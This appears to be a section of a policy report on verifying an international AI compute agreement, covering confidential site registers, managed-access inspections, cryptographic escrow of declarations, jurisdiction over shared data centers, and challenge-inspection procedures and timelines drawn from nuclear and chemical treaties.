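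Better inspection procedures can also reduce the conflict. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors continuous access to a single Soviet missile factory. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the Soviet Union could have hidden some violations, but the United States considered the risk acceptable.

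Their evidence comes mostly from what officials wrote and said about secrecy. Officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may cite secrecy because it is a respectable objection, so the theory probably explains some failures less well than it appears to. In 2019 Coe and Vaynman described monitoring at Iran's civilian nuclear plants as low-risk because it revealed little about Iran's other secrets. However, those plants were among the targets of the attacks on Iran six years later. The monitoring may not have helped the attackers, but a site that holds no other secrets can still be attacked.

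### Separating compliance data from other secrets

War on the Rocks argues that an AI agreement should be designed for "filterability". Monitoring should show whether a state is complying without revealing its other secrets. The state should also be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having only their promise to ignore what they see.

Even routine data can reveal a lot. Suppose Site A reports each day how busy its chips are, and the figure stays at 95% for 60 days, then drops to 20% for a week. A rival could guess that a large training run has just ended and that a new model may appear in a few months. The rival would learn much less if Site A reported only once a quarter that it had stayed within the limit, but that report could arrive long after a violation.

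Software could check the daily figures inside the data center and raise an alarm only if something looked wrong. Both sides would have to trust the software and the chips it runs on. War on the Rocks calls it conjecture that such a system would withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could compromise sensitive information. They recommend using confidentiality-preserving technology, much of it still untested, and thoroughly vetting any device that reads network traffic.

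The article adds that stored data becomes more revealing over time, because better AI can combine it with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A state deciding what to disclose in 2027 has to consider what its rival could work out in 2032. An authority could reduce the problem by deleting detailed records after an agreed period, but it would lose evidence it might need to reconstruct an old violation.

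No design removes all doubt, so governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have helped distinguish explosions from earthquakes but created more opportunities for spying. The treaty the two governments signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

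### Confidential exchange, managed access and rough locations

The simplest protection is to keep the register confidential between the parties that need it, as the United States and Russia largely did with the detailed site data they exchanged under START. This limits the number of copies that someone could steal. If each government holding the list had a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 2% with two governments and about 33% with 40. But a bilateral exchange gives the list to the rival with the most reason to use it.

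Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the compliance concern some other way. At a data center, the host could hide customer names and turn off screens while inspectors counted chips.

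The protections also make cheating easier. Suppose a classified hall has 40 cabinets, and the host lets inspectors choose five to open. If eight cabinets contain undeclared AI servers, the inspectors have about a 69% chance of opening at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 12.5%. That cabinet could hold 32 H100s, twice the MIRI limit. Managed access is therefore better suited to an agreement about large clusters, unless inspectors can check the remaining cabinets by another method, such as measuring their power use.

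A state could also declare rough locations, such as the number of sites in each 100 km by 100 km square. This would hide a small cluster fairly well but not a large campus, which analysts could find by searching the square. It would also weaken the check for undeclared sites. If a state has four sites in a square but declares three, it can claim that the first three a rival finds are the declared ones. The rival would have to find all four to prove that the declaration was incomplete.

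### Committing to a list without showing it

Philippe and colleagues propose a cryptographic escrow that keeps exact locations secret without letting the state alter its declaration later. The state fixes the whole declaration at the start and reveals the entries in stages. The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits long. A small change to the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a well-protected file from its hash.

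With four sites, it works like this:

1. The state writes an entry for each site, adds a long random number to each and calculates their hashes, H1 to H4.
2. It hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34. It then hashes H12 and H34 together to get the top hash.
3. It gives the other side only the top hash, which would fit on a slip of paper.
4. To reveal Site 4, it hands over that entry and its random number, along with H3 and H12.
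5. The other side calculates H4, H34 and the top hash. If the result matches the one on the paper, the entry was in the original declaration and has not changed.

The other side learns only that entries for the first three sites exist. Without the random numbers, a rival could guess an entry by hashing every plausible combination of location and chip count until one matched. Inspectors also supply their own random number, which shows that the state prepared the entry after receiving that number.

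For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues divide a map into a grid of 151,200 points, roughly 1.8 km apart from north to south and 1.4 km from east to west. They give every point an entry, even if it only records that nothing is there, and expect only 100 to 200 points to have sites. Revealing one entry would require 18 supporting hashes. A similar grid covering China would have about 8 million points and require about 24 hashes per entry, which an ordinary computer could handle easily.

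The grid solves the problem with rough locations. If the United States found a suspicious building in another state, it could ask for the entry at those coordinates. If the host state showed that it had declared a site there, an inspection could wait. Otherwise, it would have to admit that the entry was empty and accept a special inspection. It could not add the site after learning that someone had found it. If Iran had made such a commitment a year before it declared Fordow, the IAEA could have checked whether the plant was already on the list.

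To cheat, a state would need two different entries with the same hash. Finding such a pair for a sound 256-bit function would take about 2^128 attempts, or more than 10 billion years at 10^21 attempts a second. But the function may have an unknown flaw, and researchers have broken older ones. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining functions chosen by each side, so that the commitment holds if at least one of them is secure.

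The escrow proves that a declaration hasn't changed, but it can't show whether the declaration was true. A state can commit to an entry listing 8,000 chips at a site with 12,000, or to an empty entry where it has a secret data center. Inspectors should choose which entries to open, because a state that chose the order itself could leave the false ones until last. If 10 of 150 entries were false and inspectors picked 20 at random, they would have about a 77% chance of opening at least one false entry.

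The proposal would also be harder to apply to AI sites than to North Korea's weapons. It assumes that North Korea would freeze its program and stop moving weapons between sites, with satellites used to detect movement. Data centers constantly receive new chips and send away broken ones, so the state would have to make a new commitment at each update. Each commitment could include the hash of the previous one so that the state couldn't rewrite the history. Until the state opened the entries, though, the authority could not compare the total number of chips with sales records.

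*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A state might use such a proof to show that its secret entries add up to the total of 9.85 million H100-equivalents. But the proof would cover only the numbers the state had entered, so inspectors would still have to count chips.

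The idea is still developing, and no state appears to have used a cryptographic escrow in an arms control agreement. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, proposed an earlier version for states reluctant to declare their warheads. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests that a state could limit its missiles without a treaty and use a protected declaration to show randomly chosen empty silos to satellites. That version would be less useful for AI because satellites can't see the chips inside a data center.

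If every stage goes ahead, the other side eventually gets the full list. The escrow delays the risk of attack until the two sides have built some trust, and lets the state stop disclosing if relations get worse. It could be valuable for military sites and mid-sized clusters, where secrecy still offers some protection, but it would be pointless for a campus that is visible in satellite images.

### Lists joined to a promise not to attack

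India and Pakistan have instead promised not to attack the nuclear installations they disclose to each other. They exchange the coordinates every year on 1 January. Their prime ministers signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in January 1991. Indian Defense News' *India, Pakistan Exchange List of Nuclear Installations* (2026) traces the agreement to Pakistan's fear that a large Indian military exercise in 1986 might lead to an attack on its enrichment plant at Kahuta, similar to Israel's attack on Osirak.

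The lists are secret, and neither government comments publicly on what the other has added or omitted. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, so it offers almost no assurance that the lists are complete. But the exchanges have continued through the 1999 Kargil conflict and several later crises. The 35th annual exchange took place on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after four days of fighting between the two countries.

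That fighting may have tested the promise. Reports at the time said India had struck Kirana Hills, a site near Pakistan's Mushaf air base that Khan (2026), in *Why Kirana Hills Matters*, describes as strategically sensitive because of its nuclear history. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said there had been no deliberate attack. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), an Indian weapon that circles looking for radars might have failed to find one and come down there by accident. Outsiders don't know whether Kirana Hills is on Pakistan's list, so they can't tell whether the accident, if it happened, involved a declared site.

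The record shows that hostile states will sometimes exchange locations. It can't show that the two countries have been honest, and each may have listed mainly places the other already knew. The promise also may not be what has prevented attacks, because both countries have nuclear weapons and would fear retaliation without it.

The United States and China could make a similar promise about declared data centers. It would have to cover sabotage and hacking as well as bombing, and a government could sabotage or hack a data center and deny responsibility. The promise would also conflict with a treaty like MIRI's, which permits force as a last resort. If it protected only states that complied, a state could lose its protection through a false accusation. India and Pakistan avoided this problem because their promise doesn't depend on whether the lists are accurate.

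## Who would hold the register, and what follows a false declaration

India and Pakistan can exchange their lists through two foreign ministries, but a register that many states rely on needs someone to keep the data, pay the inspectors and decide whether a disputed entry is a violation. Technical studies often don't address who would do these jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, divide an AI agreement into rules, institutions and technical checks, but analyze only the checks and don't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

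### Three possible holders

In the simplest arrangement, the United States and China would exchange declarations and each keep a copy, as in the yearly exchange MIRI sketches for an early stage.

The full MIRI draft creates a Coalition Technical Body to keep the register and coordinate routine checks. It also creates an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, which sets policy, approves challenge inspections, and appoints the technical body's director-general for a four-year term. The council can recall the director-general.

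The third option is a near-universal agency like Belfield's International AI Agency. Belfield focuses on what the agency would do rather than how it would vote, so the table uses the voting rules of the IAEA, his model for the agency.

| | US-China exchange | MIRI's council and technical body | Agency on the IAEA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | The two governments | The technical body, the United States and China | Agency staff, while other governments mostly see conclusions |
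| Who pays | Each government pays its own staff | Council members | All members, with rich ones paying most |
| Who can order an inspection | Nobody, unless the two agree on a quota | The council, for challenge inspections | Staff, within agreed limits, and the board can demand more access |
| Who can block one | The host | The United States or China | In practice, a host that refuses entry |

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Both countries would therefore receive Brazil's register, but Brazil would have no matching right to see theirs.

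The vetoes are a bigger weakness. The council needs consensus to approve a challenge inspection, and the draft doesn't exclude a member under suspicion from the decision. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory. Each would still run its own intelligence effort, and inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. But the council is least likely to act in the case that matters most, a hidden site in one of the two leading AI powers.

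If the suspected state could not vote, the accuser would be the only voter left on a two-member council. That may be acceptable, since New START also gave each side the right to inspect the other. The two powers could let each other use some of the draft's 20 challenge inspections a year without the council's approval.

Belfield would build his agency in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test the most capable models, then set up ways to share their results. Governments would next agree on common standards at summits. The agency would then begin monitoring compliance, at first by checking that companies had published what they promised. Trial audits of data centers would come last. The chip registry is part of his separate Secure Chips Agreement and could start sooner, with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

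In September 2024, Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could supervise its members but would receive no Chinese declarations. The United States and China have since begun a dialogue on AI, although Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

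### From the operator to the authority

In any of these arrangements, the information would start with companies and pass through their governments:

1. A national law requires operators to report their clusters.
2. A national regulator checks the reports and combines them.
3. The government submits the national declaration.
4. The authority compares it with other records and sends inspectors.
5. The government makes the operator let them in.

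Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to have a National Authority that deals with the OPCW. According to a statement on India's chemical weapons law, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, officials will have to collect data continuously, and to deadlines, from industrial sites across the country. Belfield suggests that governments could give AI companies a strong incentive to report by letting them accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply.

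An authority could save effort by certifying national regulators instead of inspecting companies. Belfield contrasts his proposed agency with an earlier proposal for an International AI Organisation, which would certify whole jurisdictions, broadly as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. That could work well against careless companies, but much less well against a government that hides its own cluster, because the regulator works for that government.

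National law can also undermine the last step. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for making companies comply, but the same law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

The draft requires each state to "ensure" that covered clusters within its jurisdiction are in declared facilities. On a literal reading, a state breaks the agreement if a company deceives its regulator, even if the regulator did everything it reasonably could. A duty to make reasonable efforts would be fairer, but it would let a government hide chips behind a front company and claim to have been fooled. The strict duty seems better, provided that the penalties distinguish a state that was deceived from one that hid the chips itself.

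### Which country declares a shared site

"Within its jurisdiction" is ambiguous when a site involves several countries. A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2026), so two states can each have a valid claim to jurisdiction over the same data center.

Suppose a data center in Malaysia holds 6,000 chips that belong to a Japanese leasing company. An American cloud provider runs them and rents them to an Indian developer. If Malaysia, Japan and the United States all declare the chips, the world total will be 12,000 too high unless the authority matches the serial numbers. If each assumes another has declared them, the register will omit all 6,000.

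The host state should probably make the main declaration, because only it can readily admit inspectors. The other states would supply reports to check that declaration against.

| State | Connection | What it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Host | The full site entry |
| Japan | Chip owner | Serial numbers, and where the owner believes the chips are |
| United States | Cloud provider | Sites the provider runs abroad, and its large customers there |
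| India | User | Large training runs the developer plans |

Foreign military bases need an exception, since the host state may have no right to enter them. The state that controls access to the base should make the declaration instead.

The American reports would be especially useful. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, in 123 countries. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value. Using an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, Richardson and colleagues calculate the share over which Washington might claim authority:

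0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The 76% figure is very rough. It uses money as a measure of computing capacity, includes planned projects and relies on data that ends in the third quarter of 2024. Information on Chinese projects is scarce, and 36% of the investment value has no identified operator.

A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, because the host could forbid the American provider to report to Washington, and the company would then have to break one country's law or the other's. A government that wanted to hide a site would avoid an American operator anyway, so the second set of reports would reveal careless omissions more often than deliberate ones.

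### Taiwan and states outside the agreement

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so a register that tracks chips from the factory needs Taiwan's participation. But China claims Taiwan and would be unlikely to accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent, in which IAEA inspectors work in Taiwan under a three-way agreement with the United States. They suggest that Taiwan could similarly declare itself bound by an AI agreement and open its sites to inspection.

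The IAEA precedent solves the problem of Taiwan's status but not the problem of secrecy. The IAEA doesn't give its Taiwanese data to China, whereas MIRI's technical body would have to give China everything it received. Taiwan would in effect be sending the locations of its computing sites to the government most likely to attack them. It could share full records of the chips it exports and let only the technical body see its domestic sites, but this would need an exception to the rule that the body can't filter what it passes on.

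States that stay out owe no declaration, so the authority can't accuse them of a false one. The MIRI draft relies on incentives instead. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement uses the same incentive, which he argues would keep working because chips go out of date quickly and states can't usefully stockpile them. He acknowledges that it would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, and that big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. Withholding new chips also wouldn't affect the chips a country already has.

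A member could leave the MIRI agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its covered clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. It might work on a small state, but if the United States or China withdrew, the other would have no obvious way to enforce it. MIRI mentions stronger options, such as switches that let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters.

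### Late entries, errors, refusals and concealment

A register may be inaccurate for reasons ranging from a forgotten form to a secret weapons project. The table lists ways an authority could tell the main cases apart and the first steps it might take in each.

| Case | Example | Telling evidence | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late entry | A new hall appears three weeks after the deadline | Delivery records agree with the late entry | Written explanation and a closer check next time |
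| Honest error | A university overlooks three servers it bought secondhand | Genuine invoices, and no attempt to hide the servers | Correction, and a search for similar mistakes |
| Refusal of access | A host keeps inspectors out of one hall | Whether the host offers another way to check | A short deadline, then a demand to turn the hall off |
| Deliberate concealment | A front company hides 10,000 chips | False papers, disguised deliveries, altered serial numbers | Removal of the chips and sanctions |

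The MIRI draft doesn't grade violations in this way. Once the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include force. The council would presumably be lenient about a violation involving three servers, but a small state might want the text to guarantee that.

The draft also contains a severe presumption that anyone who carries out unauthorized AI development beyond the training limits is trying to build superintelligence. This applies to training, so failing to register a cluster wouldn't trigger it on its own. But inspectors might find 10,000 undeclared chips with their logs erased and be unable to tell whether anyone had trained a model on them. The burden of explanation should then grow with the size of the cluster, because few people would leave that many chips off the register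 by accident.

A refusal to allow inspection is the hardest case to interpret, because the host may be protecting a secret that has nothing to do with AI. For sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors. A host that also rejects those alternatives has a much weaker excuse.

### A disputed warehouse

Suppose the United States suspects that a warehouse in another member state, one that isn't on the council, contains 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents. Under the MIRI draft, the dispute would go as follows.

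| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The United States notifies the state, the director-general and the council |
| 36 hours | The state acknowledges the complaint |
| 5 days | The state explains what the warehouse is for |
| None | The council reviews the evidence and may ask the technical body for documents or closed technical meetings |
| None | The United States and China agree to a challenge inspection |
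| 24 hours after that decision | The state admits the inspectors |
| None | The council decides whether there was a violation and chooses penalties |

If the explanation was unconvincing and the council acted immediately, inspectors could be inside on day 6. The United States could also skip the exchange of letters and request an inspection at once. Both governments must approve the inspectors, which could cause delay unless they agree on a list in advance, as intended in the draft.

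The procedure could stall at the steps that have no deadline. If the state was a close partner of China, China could block the inspection by withholding its consent. If China allowed the inspection and the inspectors found the chips, it could still block the penalties. A deadline for the council would help only if the agreement also settled what happens if the council misses it.

### How the chemical and nuclear systems handle the same dispute

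The chemical treaty settles that question in favor of inspection. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, states should try to resolve doubts between themselves whenever possible, but they keep the right to request a challenge inspection. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. A single powerful state therefore can't block an inspection of itself or an ally.

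Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant feature of the convention, but no state appears ever to have requested one. Governments may fear exposing their intelligence sources, provoking a request in return or finding nothing. The right to request one may still have deterred some cheating, but there is no way to measure how much. The procedure is also slower than MIRI's. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the suspected area, about five days in total.

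Penalties have been slower still. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, more than seven years after it joined with an incomplete declaration. The convention lets them take serious cases to the UN Security Council, but in 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to sanction Syria for using chemical weapons.

The IAEA's board can find by majority vote that a state has breached its safeguards agreement, and must then report the state to the Security Council. The board found Iran noncompliant in September 2005, three years after the Natanz site became public. It voted to report Iran the following February, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. The board reported North Korea in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear bomb.

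A referral would be even less useful against the two leading AI powers, since both have a permanent veto in the Security Council. The real penalty for either would be that the other stopped complying. That could strongly deter a government that valued the agreement, but it might not deter one that expected to win a race.

### Whether detection would come in time

For each delay in the MIRI procedure, the table shows the smallest hidden cluster that could reach each level of training before the delay ended, under the draft's assumptions about speed.

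| Delay | H100-equivalents needed for 10^24 FLOP | H100-equivalents needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (access after the council approves) | 11,700 | 1.2 million |
| 6 days (explanation, then access) | 1,950 | 195,000 |
| 90 days (between register updates) | 130 | 13,000 |

A cluster of 130 H100-equivalents could start the day after one update and pass the prohibited level just before the next. More frequent updates wouldn't reveal it, because a state hiding the cluster would leave it out of every update. They would help with declared sites, though, where an operator might rewire a hall or install new chips. The IAEA sets its inspection goals by how long a state would need to turn material into a bomb: about a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. An AI authority could similarly require weekly updates from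 the largest sites and quarterly ones from small clusters.

Passing the limit would not necessarily cause a disaster, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current methods. Suppose the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass the limit in 28 hours but need 117 days to reach the dangerous level. If someone became suspicious on day 30 and inspectors got in on day 36, 81 days would remain. A cluster of 100,000 would need only 12 days, so someone would have to become suspicious in the first five or six. The procedure is therefore fast enough for mid-sized clusters, provided that someone notices them and the council doesn't stall.

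The council's procedure is far too slow if the owner of a declared site openly breaks the rules. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 26 hours. Inspectors on site might notice at once, but writing to the council wouldn't stop the run in time. The draft mentions chips that the council could disable remotely, though presumably both members would have to agree, including the one whose chips they were. Scher and colleagues describe a better option elsewhere, in which chips stop working unless several parties keep renewing the licenses. Either state could then stop the other's chips by refusing to renew, without needing its consent. This depends on secure hardware that doesn't yet exist.

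### Starting with voluntary or bilateral disclosure

No government is close to accepting the full procedure, but a weaker start might help. MIRI suggests adding binding limits only after the United States and China have exchanged yearly declarations and tested the checks on each other. Belfield notes that the IAEA also began modestly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came more than a decade after its founding.

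Starting small would let officials discover any differences in how they count chips before a discrepancy led to an accusation. Each side could also easily compare the other's declaration with its own intelligence. If China listed 40 large sites and the United States already knew of 43, American negotiators would learn something about China's honesty or record keeping.

The objection to a slow start is that it gives everyone warning of the coming limits and time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI sites probably don't exist yet but could be built as governments recognize the stakes. Suppose a country acquires 3 million H100-equivalents a year and diverts 1% of them during a two-year voluntary phase. It would enter the binding agreement with 60,000 hidden H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days.

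This is a good argument against a long voluntary phase, but a weaker one against having any. If governments wait for a complete treaty, states can hide chips in the meantime without making any declaration that others could later prove false. The first records should include the serial numbers and buyers of all new AI chips, because the history of a chip sold without a record is hard to reconstruct, while a list of large sites adds little to what satellites show. Belfield's six companies could begin reporting this information before any inspector visits a data center. China would have to add Huawei and its other chipmakers, or the record would leave out the chips that American officials would most want to count.
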